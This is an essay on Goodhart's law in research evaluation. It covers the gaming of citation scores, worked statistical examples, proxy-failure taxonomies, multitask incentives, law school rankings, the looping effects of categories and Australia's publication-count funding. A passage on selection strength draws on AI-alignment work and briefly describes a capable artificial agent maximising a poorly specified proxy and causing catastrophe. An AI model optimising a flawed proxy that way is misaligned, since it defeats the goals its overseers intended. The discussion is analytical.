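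The size of the reward therefore matters. β is small for a promotion committee that glances at citation counts alongside six letters of reference, and large for a ministry that allocates its budget by citation counts. The reward also has to reach someone who can change the score. Britain's quality-related funding goes to universities, so it affects an individual economist only through the university's rules on hiring and promotion.

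Researchers can easily raise their scores without doing better work, for example by citing their own papers or publishing one study as three. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, mention a group who posted six fake papers full of citations to their own work, after which their citation scores on Google Scholar rose sharply. But a score can still rank researchers correctly if better researchers find it easier to pad. Suppose a pointless paper takes a strong researcher two weeks and a weak one two months. Everyone pads, but the strong pad most, so the ranking stays in the right order, although the weeks spent on pointless papers are wasted. The economist Michael Spence analysed this kind of situation in 1973, and Frankel and Kartik note that under his condition an evaluator can still match each reward exactly to the person's quality.

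The argument depends mainly on the premise that researchers differ in how far they game. If everyone had the same γ, every score would rise by the same amount, and the evaluator could subtract it, however large the reward. A uniform γ is unlikely in practice, because researchers differ in their scruples, how badly they need the next contract and how well they know the rules.

It also matters whether the researchers who game a measure most are the better researchers. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive link in school tests, since a comfortable background helps with both real preparation and test coaching. They find a negative link plausible among online sellers, because those who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. In research, the link could be positive or negative. A large, well-run laboratory may be good at both science and self-promotion, but a researcher with weak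 results has more reason to pad their record.

### A worked example

Suppose the quality of researchers follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each researcher's score is their quality plus an independent random error with the same distribution. Half of the score's variance then comes from quality, so the best estimate of someone's quality is half their score, and someone who scores 3 has an estimated quality of 1.5. The correlation between score and quality is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If an evaluator picks two researchers at random, the one with the higher score is the better researcher 75 per cent of the time.

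Now someone attaches a reward to the score, and researchers start to game it by different amounts, independently of their quality and of the error. Gaming, measured from its average, has a variance of 2. The score's variance rises to 4, and only a quarter of it comes from quality. A score of 3 now predicts quality of 0.75, the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, and the higher scorer of two researchers is the better one 67 per cent of the time. The correlation between score and gaming is 0.71, the same as the correlation between score and quality before the reward. Frankel and Kartik (2019) derive the general version in *Muddled Information*: as stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about what they would have done anyway.

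An evaluator who notices the change can re-estimate the relation and halve every prediction. This removes the systematic overestimate but cannot fix the ranking, because halving all the predictions keeps them in the same order.

If everyone instead games by 2 points, the researcher who scored 3 now scores 5, and all the other scores rise by the same amount. The ranking is as informative as it was before the reward, with a correlation of 0.71. An evaluator who knows about the 2 points will still predict a quality of 1.5 for this researcher, but one who does not will predict 2.5. Equal gaming therefore distorts comparisons with earlier years, or with a country where nobody games, but not comparisons within the group.

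Finally, suppose that gaming adds as much to each researcher's score as their quality does, so that better researchers game more. The score is then twice their quality plus error, and its correlation with quality is 2/√5, or 0.89. The score is now a better guide to quality than it was before the reward, although all four premises hold. The conclusion therefore also requires that gaming does not rise closely with quality.

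### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Gaming is only one way a score can lose its connection to quality. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Their examples mostly concern wind and schools, but each variant has a counterpart in research.

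Regressional failure happens because selecting for high scores also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a foundation gives prizes to the year's most cited papers. Some of these papers are excellent, but others were helped by coming out in the week their topic was in the news. In the worked example, researchers with a score of 3 have an average quality of only 1.5, even before anyone games the measure. Selection also weakens the correlation between score and quality, which falls from 0.71 among all researchers to about 0.38 among the top tenth of scorers. Manheim gives the example of basketball, where taller players tend to be better, but the best few players among the very tall are unlikely to be the tallest.

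Manheim and Garrabrant think that every inexact measure is subject to this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, nevertheless describes it as apparently the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the right amount by which to discount a high score. In the worked example, that amount is half.

Extremal failure occurs when scores go beyond the range in which anyone has checked that they track quality. Suppose a university finds that, among staff who publish one to six papers a year, those who publish more also do more good work. It then recruits someone who publishes eighty. Hardly anyone can design, run and write up eighty studies in a year, so the count probably reflects something else, such as membership of a large physics collaboration that lists every member on every paper. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a change in regime. They distinguish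 it from a case in which the relation between papers and good work was always curved, but the university fitted a straight line to the part it had observed. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal failure harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because a proxy may seem to work well until there is strong pressure to optimize it.

Causal failure comes from the evaluator's own intervention. Suppose good research groups attract collaborators from abroad, so papers with foreign co-authors are better on average. If a ministry then requires every project to have a foreign co-author, it may get the same research with longer author lists, and co-authorship will no longer distinguish the good groups from the rest. In Manheim's classroom example, students near the front tend to get better grades, but the pattern will probably disappear if the teacher moves the weakest students there.

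In adversarial failure, people whose goals differ from the evaluator's cause the damage. Manheim and Garrabrant include Campbell's law in this category. Sometimes these people already have a goal and exploit the measure to reach it. For example, scholars who want their method to spread may cite each other because they know that hiring committees count citations. In other cases, the evaluator creates the motive by rewarding high scores on the measure, and a chemist who used to publish whole studies starts splitting each one into four papers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

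Gaming accounts for only adversarial failure. Regressional and extremal failure can result from selection alone, and causal failure can occur even when a ministry acts in good faith. If citation counts start to agree less with expert grades among the winners of a competition, that alone does not show that anyone has gamed the counts.

### Rewarding one task at the expense of another

The gaming in the worked example changes the scores but not the research. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* how a reward can make the work itself worse, even if the measure remains accurate.

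Holmström and Milgrom consider an employer who wants several things from an employee but can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills that were tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, a university can count a biologist's papers but cannot easily see how carefully she checks her data.

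In the model, the biologist divides her effort between writing papers (task 1) and checking data (task 2), and C is what the effort costs her. B is the value of her work to the university, which can pay only for papers, at a rate α. If the biologist does not mind risk, the best rate is

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more writing, B₂ is the value of a little more checking, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of checking she gives up for each extra unit of writing. Suppose another hour of writing is worth £100 to the university, an hour of checking is worth £160, and each extra hour of writing takes half an hour away from checking. The lost checking is worth £80, so the university should pay £20 for an hour's worth of papers. If an hour of checking is worth £240, the lost checking is worth £120, so the best rate is minus £20 and the university would do better to discourage publication.

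Doing one task may also make the other easier. For example, writing up a result can expose mistakes in the data. C₁₂ is then negative, and the university should pay more than £100, because it gets extra checking along with the papers. Much of the disagreement about rewarding publications could be about the value of C₁₂, which probably varies between fields and between people.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks where an hour spent on one is an hour taken from the other. They prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed salary with no reward for output on the measured task, even when the employer can measure that output well. The proof assumes people will do a certain amount of work without extra pay. On a fixed salary, the biologist is willing to split those hours as the university asks, but even the smallest payment for papers makes her spend them all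 on writing. Someone who cares about being right would respond less strongly. Even without such an extreme response, the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the reward for the measured one should be.

The biologist's paper count is already a correct record of her writing. A more accurate count would not solve her problem, which arises because the university has no record of the checking.

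### Worse methods without gaming

The biologist at least responds to her pay. Smaldino and McElreath describe how methods could deteriorate even if nobody did. They simulate 100 laboratories that never cheat and never change their methods in response to rewards. Each laboratory puts a fixed level of effort, e, between 1 and 100, into avoiding false results. Effort slows it down, so its chance of starting a study in any period is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀(e). Only one in ten new hypotheses is true. In the runs that matter here, every laboratory detects a true effect 80 per cent of the time, and the chance that it mistakes a false hypothesis for a true one is

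0.8 / (1 + 0.2e)

Journals in the simulation accept every new positive result and no new negative ones. The formulas then give the following results for a laboratory at the starting level of effort and one at the minimum:

| | Effort 75 | Effort 1 |
|---|---|---|
| False hypotheses that test positive | 5% | 67% |
| Studies that lead to a paper | 12.5% | 68% |
| Papers that are wrong | 36% | 88% |

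The careless laboratory also starts studies more often, so it publishes almost nine times as many papers.

In each period, one of the older laboratories closes. The simulation then draws ten laboratories at random, and the one with the most accumulated credit, mainly from publications, founds a new one. The new laboratory inherits its founder's methods, with occasional small random changes. Over a million periods, average effort falls to a low level and most published findings are false. This happens because careless laboratories found more new ones, just as a successful professor places more students in academic jobs.

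Smaldino and McElreath then tested whether repeating earlier studies to check them (replication) would stop the decline. They set the penalty for a finding that failed to replicate at 100 times the credit for a new paper. Effort declined more slowly but still fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in the runs where the habit of replicating could evolve. In the corrected version, effort still declines, but laboratories turn almost entirely to replication for a while, because low-effort replications are easy to publish, and then return to low-effort new research.

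Other assumptions matter more than the coding error. *The natural selection of good science* (2020) assumes that laboratories can also spend effort on theory to choose better hypotheses. A field then settles into one of two stable states, with either careful laboratories that produce few false positives or laboratories that make minimal effort and produce many false positives. Replication alone does not produce the good state, though it can help theory sustain it.

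The historical evidence for the decline is thin. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect small effects was 0.24, and it did not rise over time despite repeated appeals from statisticians. This fits a system that does not reward rigour, but it does not show that rigour declined. Moreover, in the runs described above, effort declines while power stays fixed.

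The simulation also fits Strathern's sentence poorly, because the number of papers was never a good measure of rigour in it. As soon as the laboratories differ in effort, the careless ones publish more.

### How hard the evaluator selects

A flawed score may be good enough to reject the weakest third of applicants and still be useless for choosing the best one in a hundred. Recent mathematical work on this comes mostly from research on artificial intelligence, where a program searches for whatever scores highest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also give the example of judging scientists by their citations. They write the measure as the goal plus an error and ask what happens to the goal as the evaluator requires a higher score. The answer depends on how common extreme values are, and a distribution in which they are relatively common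 is said to have a heavy tail.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) distinguishes four outcomes as the cutoff for selection on a measure rises. With no Goodhart effect, the measure stays correlated with the goal among those selected, and their average quality approaches its maximum. In the benign case, the correlation fades to zero, but average quality still approaches its maximum. In the weak case, average quality never exceeds a level short of the maximum, however high the cutoff. In the strong case, average quality falls to its minimum.

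The worked example is a mild case because quality and error both follow normal distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in such cases the correlation between the measure and quality among those selected fades extremely slowly as the bar rises, and a higher bar still selects better researchers.

They find a worse result when quality has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, which has a heavy tail. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1, and an evaluator accepts only scores above 10. To pass, the worst candidates need an error of more than 10, and the best need more than 9. Under a power law, errors above a threshold exceed it on average by an amount proportional to the threshold. If the exponent of the power law is 3.5, the worst candidates who pass have an average score of about 16.7 and the best have 16. Among those who pass, a higher score is therefore weak evidence of lower quality.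 As the evaluator raises the threshold, the average quality of those selected first improves and then falls back towards the average for all candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for errors with thick tails. If the overall correlation is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that limit is about the top half. A funder that supports the top tenth would need a correlation of 0.995, far higher than anyone could expect from a research score.

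Citation counts are very uneven, and the unevenness may come from luck or from quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when quality has the heavier tail, the measure becomes excellent at the very top. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how stronger selection goes from useful to useless to harmful as the tail of the error grows heavier relative to that of the goal. Nobody observes quality directly, so an evaluator can't easily find out which tail is heavier for citation counts.

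Even the tails are an unreliable guide when the error depends on quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which large errors occur mostly among the worst candidates. The average quality of those selected then falls towards zero, and it falls faster when the error has a lighter tail.

How strongly a proxy is optimised also matters. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result about artificial agents, which it calls Goldilocks' law. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises a poorly specified proxy brings about a catastrophe, but a suitable proxy can improve on the present situation if the agent is constrained tightly enough. Research evaluation has no optimiser that powerful, but the result supports the same preference for moderate pressure.

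Most of this mathematics assumes that the candidates are fixed, but a reward also changes how they behave. If most researchers game the measure a little and a small minority game it enormously, the reward creates a heavy tail in the error. That minority may hardly affect a comparison of whole departments but still take most of the places on a list of the top hundred researchers.

### When a target stays informative

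In Frankel and Kartik's model, the damage depends on a single quantity, k, which is the manipulability of the score times the spread (standard deviation) of gaming ability, divided by the spread of the quality that the evaluator wants to know. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the correlation between score and quality is

1 / √(1 + β²k²)

With β at 1, the correlation is 0.97 when k is 0.25, 0.71 when k is 1 and 0.45 when k is 2. A target can therefore stay informative if the reward is small, the score is hard to manipulate, researchers game it to a similar extent or they differ greatly in quality. As with the 2.1, a citation count that works fairly well for all the chemists in a country may fail among five finalists for a professorship, because they are all good.

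A score also remains informative when the easiest way to raise it is to do better work. If a ministry pays chemists for new compounds that an independent laboratory has made from their instructions, the chemists have to supply instructions that work. The evaluator still has to avoid setting the threshold so high that mostly luck decides who reaches it, and has to check again how scores relate to the quality of the work when they move beyond their old range.

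## Measures that make a field resemble the measure

The usual explanations of why targets fail assume that scoring research does not change what counts as good research. Several sociologists and philosophers have dropped that assumption. They argue that evaluation can change a field until it fits the score, and the score may then look more accurate every year.

### American law schools

The best-known case comes from American law schools rather than research. The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* has ranked them every year since 1990. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the effects in *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007) and the book *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), which draws on more than 200 interviews with students, deans and other administrators. They use "reactivity" to mean that people change what they do because someone is observing or measuring them. This includes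 honest changes as well as gaming.

Espeland and Sauder trace much of this reactivity to commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of a single quantity. At the time of their study, 40 per cent of a law school's score came from its reputation among academics, lawyers and judges, 25 per cent from how selective its admissions were, 20 per cent from its graduates' success in finding jobs and passing the bar exam, and 15 per cent from its resources. Without a ranking, a school that teaches working people in the evenings and a school that produces law professors are different, and few people need to say which is better. The formula puts both on one scale, where the evening school looks like a worse version of the other. The formula gives no weight to the evening school's service to local students, so a dean who spends money on it falls behind competitors who spend theirs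 on the factors the formula includes.

They also describe a self-fulfilling prophecy, the sociologist Robert Merton's term for a false belief that comes true because people act on it. Two equally good schools might rank 45th and 55th because of a few stray answers in the reputation survey. Applicants with high test scores choose the higher-ranked school, and its university sees a success and gives it more money. Respondents to next year's survey have to rate well over a hundred schools, most of which they barely know, so they rely on the ranks they remember. A few years later the higher-ranked school has better-qualified students, more money and a stronger reputation, so the difference that the ranking first reported by mistake has become real.

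The earlier gaming example can show how large this effect might be. There, quality and error varied equally, and the correlation between score and quality was 0.71. Suppose that no school games its score, but students and money go to schools with higher scores, so that each school's quality moves halfway towards its score. The correlation between the old scores and the new quality is then 0.95.

Some of what the law schools did was ordinary gaming. The formula at first covered only full-time students, so schools could admit applicants with weaker test scores to part-time programmes. Some gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs so that they counted as employed. These tactics improved the numbers without changing the schools much. But schools also moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high admission test scores, and careers staff spent time tracking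 down graduates' job details instead of advising students. These changes altered the schools themselves. A school that uses scholarships to attract high-scoring students becomes more selective in the formula's sense, so its score is accurate. Higher Ed Dive, a trade publication, lists reduced diversity among the harms that the book reports, alongside gaming and indifference to ethics.

Interviews are better evidence of how administrators reasoned than of how much the rankings changed law schools, which would have competed for strong students anyway. Sauder and Espeland's 2006 comparison of law schools with business schools helps a little. Several publications rank American business schools using different formulas, and their results often disagree. A business school that does badly in one ranking can point to another, so no single formula becomes the model for everyone. Law schools had only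 one ranking that mattered, and they could not easily leave it. When Yale, Harvard and others stopped cooperating in late 2022, the magazine changed its formula and kept ranking them from public data.

### How a category takes hold

A dean who shifts scholarships to score better on a formula knows what she is doing. In *Kinds of People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) described a deeper change, in which people come to understand themselves through a classification. In what he called the looping effect, a classification changes the people it covers, and experts then revise it because those people have changed.

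His easiest example was multiple personality. Around 1970 a few American psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people showed the symptoms their doctors expected. Early patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists had made the larger number part of the standard description. The description would have matched the patients well, partly because they had learned their symptoms from it.

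In *Making Up People*, an essay for the London Review of Books, Hacking separates the claim that a certain kind of person did not exist before the label from the claim that it was not yet "a way to be a person", something people could experience themselves as or organise a life around. He thinks both claims are true of multiple personality in 1955. He thinks only the second is true of high-functioning autism in 1950, since there probably were a few such people, but neither they nor anyone else thought of them in that way.

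One example from research is the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. It is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. Many scientists in 1995 had records that would have given them an h-index of 40, but they could not put the number on an application, aim for 50 or worry that a younger colleague's was higher.

Hacking thought that a name has these effects only in combination with institutions, experts, a body of accepted knowledge, and people willing or obliged to fit. For the h-index, these would include universities, hiring committees, a shared belief about what number earns a professorship, and the applicants. He later rejected the idea that categories capable of looping form a special class of "human kinds" or "interactive kinds". "Looping kinds" is therefore best read as shorthand for categories that have had this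 effect, which someone has to establish case by case.

The Danish political scientist Peter Dahler-Larsen applies a similar idea to evaluation. He argues that an evaluation helps define what it is supposed to measure, and he calls the results constitutive effects. Reactivity describes what people do in response to a measure, while constitutive effects also include what they think they are doing. In *The Evaluation Society*, Dahler-Larsen (2015) looks for these effects in five areas: the content of the work, its timing, people's roles, their general view of the activity, and what they accept as knowledge about it. A national assessment every six years, for example, may discourage a historian from starting a book that will take ten. Changes in people's general view of the activity are harder to notice. A system that awards points for publications treats research as a kind of production, and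 once researchers share that view, asking how productive a philosopher has been seems like a neutral question.

Accounting researchers have studied a narrower change called surrogation, in which people treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler, who coined the term in *Lost in Translation* (2012), found that managers did this even when it worked against the strategy the measure was meant to serve. Paying managers by the measure made the tendency stronger, but it remained after the payments stopped. It was weaker when pay depended on several measures. In later experiments, managers did this after merely seeing a measure, with no extra pay attached. These studies concern business decisions, so they provide little evidence of how common surrogation is among academics.

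Surrogation differs from gaming because a person who games a score still distinguishes it from the quality it is supposed to measure. A head of department who pads her publication list knows that the extra entries don't make her research better. But if she has come to believe that a good article is one published in a top journal, she will hire and promote on that basis in good conscience, and telling her not to game the score will have no effect.

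Categories can also become established through paperwork, without anyone changing their beliefs. Bowker and Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999) traces the development of the Nursing Interventions Classification, a catalogue of what nurses do. Its designers wanted hospital records to show work that had gone unnoticed, so it includes humour and giving patients hope as well as treatments for nosebleeds. A hospital that records such work can research it and defend its cost, but it can also ration it and check whether each nurse has done enough. Bowker and Star argue that every category favours some point of view and silences another, and that this is unavoidable.

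A linguist who has spent a year compiling a dictionary of a dying language may find that the annual report form in her university's database has entries for articles, chapters and books, but none for an unfinished dictionary. So she reports a poor year, and the next year she writes an article. *Transparency At Different Levels of Scale* (Star, Bowker and Neumann, 1997) uses the word "convergence" for the process in which an information system and its users come to fit each other. When they fit well, the users stop noticing the system. In Denmark, a professor recommended a new doctoral student to colleagues by mentioning that the student already had an article at "level 2", the upper tier of the national points system. The tiers have become a convenient way to talk about quality, even though many Danish researchers reject them as a judgement of it.

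### A journal list after twenty years

Suppose a ministry plans to have its history panel give the top grade to articles from a list of approved journals. To check the list first, it gives the panel 100 articles, half of them from approved journals, with the names of authors and journals removed. The panel gives its top grade to 35 of the 50 articles from approved journals and 15 of the other 50, so the list matches the panel's judgment for 70 of the 100. Most of the 15 top-graded articles from other journals are local history, which the approved journals rarely publish.

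The ministry adopts the list anyway. Departments want top grades, so they hire only people who publish in approved journals. The local historians retire and nobody replaces them. Twenty years later, the panel consists of historians who were hired under the list. The ministry repeats the check with 100 new articles, again without names. This time the panel gives its top grade to 47 of the 50 approved articles and 2 of the 50 others. The approved journals had rejected most of those 50 others. The list and the panel now agree on 95 of the 100 articles.

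According to the ministry's own check, the list has become a much better measure over its two decades as a target. We would expect this from the constitutive account, whereas Strathern's sentence implies that the list should have become a worse measure. Nobody has cheated, and the panel graded honestly both times.

The rise from 70 to 95 has at least three possible explanations. The approved journals may have become better at finding good history. The panel's standards may have shifted towards those of the journals. Or the standards may have stayed the same while the work that the list used to misjudge disappeared. Only the first would be good news for the ministry, but all three would produce the same agreement between indicator and peer review.

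The ministry could get better evidence by giving the present panel the original 100 articles. If this panel also gives its top grade to most of the 15 local histories, standards have held, and the list looks better mainly because nobody writes such articles any more. If it marks them down, standards have changed, possibly for the better, since the new panel may have spotted weaknesses that the old one missed. The ministry would therefore also need the panel's reasons and a second opinion from historians in a country that never used a list.

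A stronger test would compare two countries that adopted different lists. If each country's panel comes to agree with its own list but not the other's, the lists have probably shaped the panels. That pattern would be hard to explain if both panels were just getting better at recognising the same quality.

Some fields have a check that neither editors nor panels control. If medical researchers converge on one kind of trial, they can still see whether later patients recover more often. Historians can use archives to refute a claim, but not to settle whether local history deserved its place in the department. The constitutive account is therefore most troubling in fields where researchers are nearly the only judges of what is good.

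It also complicates the test of Strathern's sentence proposed earlier, in which specialists grade papers without seeing their citation counts. Hiding the counts keeps them from influencing individual grades, but the specialists may have learned to judge work in a field that citation counts had already shaped. At least some graders should therefore come from outside that field.

In practice, indicators often depend on peer review from the start. Dahler-Larsen points out that the Danish points system, which was supposed to offer an objective alternative to peer review, awards points only to peer-reviewed publications and relies on committees of academics to decide which journals and publishers belong in the upper tier. If the points agree with academic reputation, that is partly because reputation helped determine them. The points system also affects peer review. He describes book editors who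 invite him to contribute a chapter, promise that it will be peer-reviewed and therefore earn points, and add that someone of his experience need not worry about rejection. Such review still qualifies the chapter for points, but readers can no longer infer much about the chapter from it.

### When somebody wanted the change

Governments often evaluate research in order to change it. Suppose a ministry rewards chemists for publishing their raw data, and twenty years later every chemist does so out of habit. The field has come to resemble the measure, and most people would call that a success. The nurses who wrote "humour" into their catalogue also wanted to change how hospitals saw nursing. On this view, calling such changes distortion assumes that the field was in good order before anyone measured it. But the historians may have neglected important subjects for decades, and the list may have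 corrected that.

Dahler-Larsen accepts a good deal of this. He rejects the idea of an authentic practice that evaluation spoils, because people have always shaped teaching and research to suit the ideas of their time. But he also gives little weight to intention. In his earlier article *Constitutive Effects of Performance Indicators*, he argued against describing the effects of indicators as "unintended consequences", since doing so presupposes that we know what was intended. Official statements are a poor guide to intentions, different people want different things from the same system, and they change their minds. Some constitutive effects may be what a government hoped for.

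He is right that an intended change can be bad and an unintended one good. Still, ignoring intentions altogether would be too lenient on the ministry. If it said that it wanted better history and got less local history instead, it is fair to judge it by its stated aim, however mixed its motives were.

Defenders of an intended change need to show a benefit that someone can confirm without using the measure. The chemists can do this, because other chemists can download the data and find mistakes. The ministry with the journal list can point only to increased agreement between its list and its panel, which would have occurred whether or not historical research had improved. The ministry would also have to consider what the field lost, since even a real improvement in research on national history might not be worth losing everyone who could read a county's medieval court records.

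Such arguments need someone in a position to make them. Dahler-Larsen recalls a conference at which a lecturer attacked a new bibliometric system. The presenter replied that scores correlated strongly with reputation, so researchers of good standing had nothing to fear. This implied that the critic was not a good researcher. To avoid that suspicion, a critic would first have to score well, and would then have less reason to complain. The problem is worse in the thought experiment, because the local historians had the strongest grounds for objecting to the list, and none of them is left in a department or on the panel by the time of the second check.

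## Counting publications: what happened when papers earned money

The history ministry and its journal list were hypothetical, but governments and universities have actually awarded money for publications. Australia's payments started the longest debate about how this money affects research.

### The Australian formula

Each Australian university receives a block operating grant from the government. From about 1990 the government used a formula to distribute the roughly 5 per cent meant for research. At first the formula counted only the money a university raised from outside sources. Universities began to report their publications in 1993, and in 1995 the government added publications and postgraduate degrees to the formula.

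In *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (2004), Linda Butler, who studied publication data at the Australian National University, calculated how much money a publication earned. In 1996, publications determined 12.5 per cent of the main research fund and about 5 per cent of the money for postgraduate awards, a total of A$32.1 million, or A$761 per publication unit. The value of a unit rose to A$1,089 in 2000 and A$3,307 in 2002. By then, a journal article counted as one unit and a book as five.

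These increases came from changes in funding, not better research. The government had accepted 22 types of publication for 1994, but after auditing a sample of universities' lists, it accepted only four: books, chapters, refereed articles and refereed conference papers. The government then divided the money among fewer publications, so each one earned more. The jump in 2002 came after the government nearly trebled the amount it distributed by formula.

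The sums involved were still small. In 1996 publications determined how about an eighth of a fund was distributed, and that fund made up about a twentieth of the operating grant, so publications affected roughly 0.6 per cent of the grant. The formula took no account of quality, so an article in *Nature* earned a university as much as one in a journal that hardly anyone cited.

### More papers, mostly in less cited journals

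Butler (2003) reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that Australia's share of papers in the Science Citation Index, a database then run by the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), had grown by 25 per cent in a decade. But the country's citation impact, roughly the number of citations per paper, had dropped from sixth among eleven OECD countries in 1988 to tenth in 1993, and the gap to ninth place was still widening.

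Butler blamed an "increased culture of evaluation". The government funded universities based on their total publication counts, and universities distributed money internally by the same counts, with little attention to quality or impact. She inferred that researchers had responded by publishing more, and that the impact of their work had declined.

Her 2004 chapter shows where the extra papers appeared. She sorted journals into quarters by their average citations per paper and calculated Australian universities' share of the world's papers in each quarter. The table gives the percentage change in that share over two periods.

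| Journals by citations per paper | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | −2 | +28 |
| Second quarter | −8 | +15 |
| Third quarter | +22 | +55 |
| Bottom quarter | −4 | +100 |

The pattern was similar in most fields, though the physical sciences also gained about 40 per cent in the top quarter. Individual universities varied more. The University of Adelaide's share of the bottom quarter tripled, while James Cook University grew fastest in the top quarter.

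Butler considered other explanations. Reforms in 1988 had turned many colleges and institutes of technology into universities, but these new institutions accounted for less than a third of the extra output. Staff numbers had grown no faster than before. Her best evidence was that output showed no turning point around 1989–93 at Australian hospitals, government research agencies and the national science organisation CSIRO, none of which received money under the formula. A change in the database, or in Australian science generally, should have affected them too. The comparison is imperfect because only the universities had just been through a major reorganisation.

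She also pointed to Spain, which from 1989 paid salary bonuses to researchers who published in roughly the top third of journals in their subject. Spanish output rose well above its long-term trend. The rise supports the idea that researchers respond to rewards for papers, although in Spain the government got the international publications it wanted.

Some of the Australian growth may have come from researchers switching from local journals to ISI journals. Universities had to prove that the journals on their lists used peer review, but the auditors accepted any ISI journal without question, so a switch saved the university some paperwork. Each switched article would appear in Butler's data as an extra Australian paper, even though the researcher had written no additional paper.

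By 1999 the government thought the count had probably increased volume "at the expense of quality", and it proposed to drop publications from the formula. The vice-chancellors' committee objected, and the government kept them in. More than half of the universities, especially the smaller ones, were earning over 10 per cent of their main research fund through publications, and one earned over 40 per cent. Central Queensland University later complained that collecting and checking its publications cost more than they brought in.

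### Did impact fall?

Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with a longer run of data and rejected Butler's main conclusion. They found that Australia's share of papers and the quality of its research, measured by citations, both rose after the government introduced evaluation and performance-based funding. They also had trouble finding a decline when they reconstructed her data. They concluded that if the funding had any effect on quality, it was "positive and not negative".

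The *Journal of Informetrics* published their article and several replies. In *When social scientists disagree*, Martin (2017) compared the two conclusions and asked how researchers could disagree so completely about one country. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in dates, comparison countries and indicators.

The science policy researcher Diana Hicks titled her reply *What year?*, and the dates are a serious problem for Butler's inference about impact. Publications entered the formula in 1995, but Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993. *The performance of Australian science*, Lab Online's account of Butler's earlier report, dates the decline to the second half of the 1980s and adds that citations kept pace with publications after that. The payments cannot have caused a decline that came before them. Butler's explanation was broader than the formula, and she compared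 two universities that had changed how they managed research in the late 1980s. But a "culture of evaluation" has no start date, so one could use it to explain almost any trend.

The dates fit the growth in output better, since output began to grow quickly at about the time universities started reporting their publications. The value of a publication unit tripled after 2000, which allows a sharper test. If payments were driving researchers towards little-cited journals, the drift should have accelerated after that increase.

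Australia's rank among countries is also an unreliable measure, because it can fall when other countries improve, even if Australian research gets no worse. *The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (2019) mentions that Denmark reversed a decline in output and citation impact in the 1980s and then improved for two decades relative to other developed countries. Butler's comparison with hospitals and CSIRO avoids this problem, but it concerns the number of papers and the journals they appeared in, so it does not show that the formula reduced the impact of university research.

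The choice of indicator matters because average and total impact can move in opposite directions. Suppose a country publishes 50 papers in journals that average eight citations per paper and 50 in journals that average two. It receives 500 citations, or five per paper. If the first group grows by 28 per cent and the second by 100 per cent, as Australian universities' shares of the top and bottom quarters did, the country publishes 164 papers and receives 712 citations. Its total rises by 42 per cent, but its average drops to 4.3, even though papers in each group are cited as often as before and the country has more well-cited papers.

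Raw averages also depend on the mix of fields. In the late 1990s a chemistry journal needed 3.61 citations per paper to reach Butler's top quarter, while a mathematics journal needed only 1.86. A country's average would therefore fall if it expanded mathematics, unless citations were normalised by field. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (2023) notes that van den Besselaar and colleagues used normalised indicators. In its own regional data, field-weighted citation scores rose along with publication counts, as van den Besselaar and colleagues would expect. It suggests that studies may contradict each other because they use different kinds of indicator.

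This does not fully reconcile the two sides, because van den Besselaar and colleagues found that average impact had risen as well as total impact. According to the Indonesian study's summary of her reply, Butler said that Australians had also published more in high-impact journals, but that growth there was slower than in low-impact ones. She also rejected the assumption that a paper in a low-impact journal must be poor research. Her point is fair, but it weakens any argument for harm based on where the extra papers appeared.

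The information scientist Loet Leydesdorff, who joined the exchange, had seen a similar dispute about Britain's research. In a post to the Sigmetrics mailing list, *The continuation of "the decline of UK science"*, he argues that two counting decisions created the apparent decline of British science in the 1980s. Analysts gave each country only a fraction of an internationally co-authored paper, so Britain lost credit as its scientists collaborated more with scientists abroad. They also used a fixed set of journals, which missed new areas of research.

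There is good evidence that Australian universities responded to the formula. Their output rose sharply, most of all in the least cited journals, while research bodies outside the formula showed no such change. It is unclear how much of the rise came from the formula and how much from universities' own pressure on staff. The evidence that the formula did harm is poor, because relative impact fell too early for the formula to be the cause, and later data contradict the claim. Neither side tested whether publication counts became less informative. Butler thought they had never measured quality, in which case there was little information to lose.

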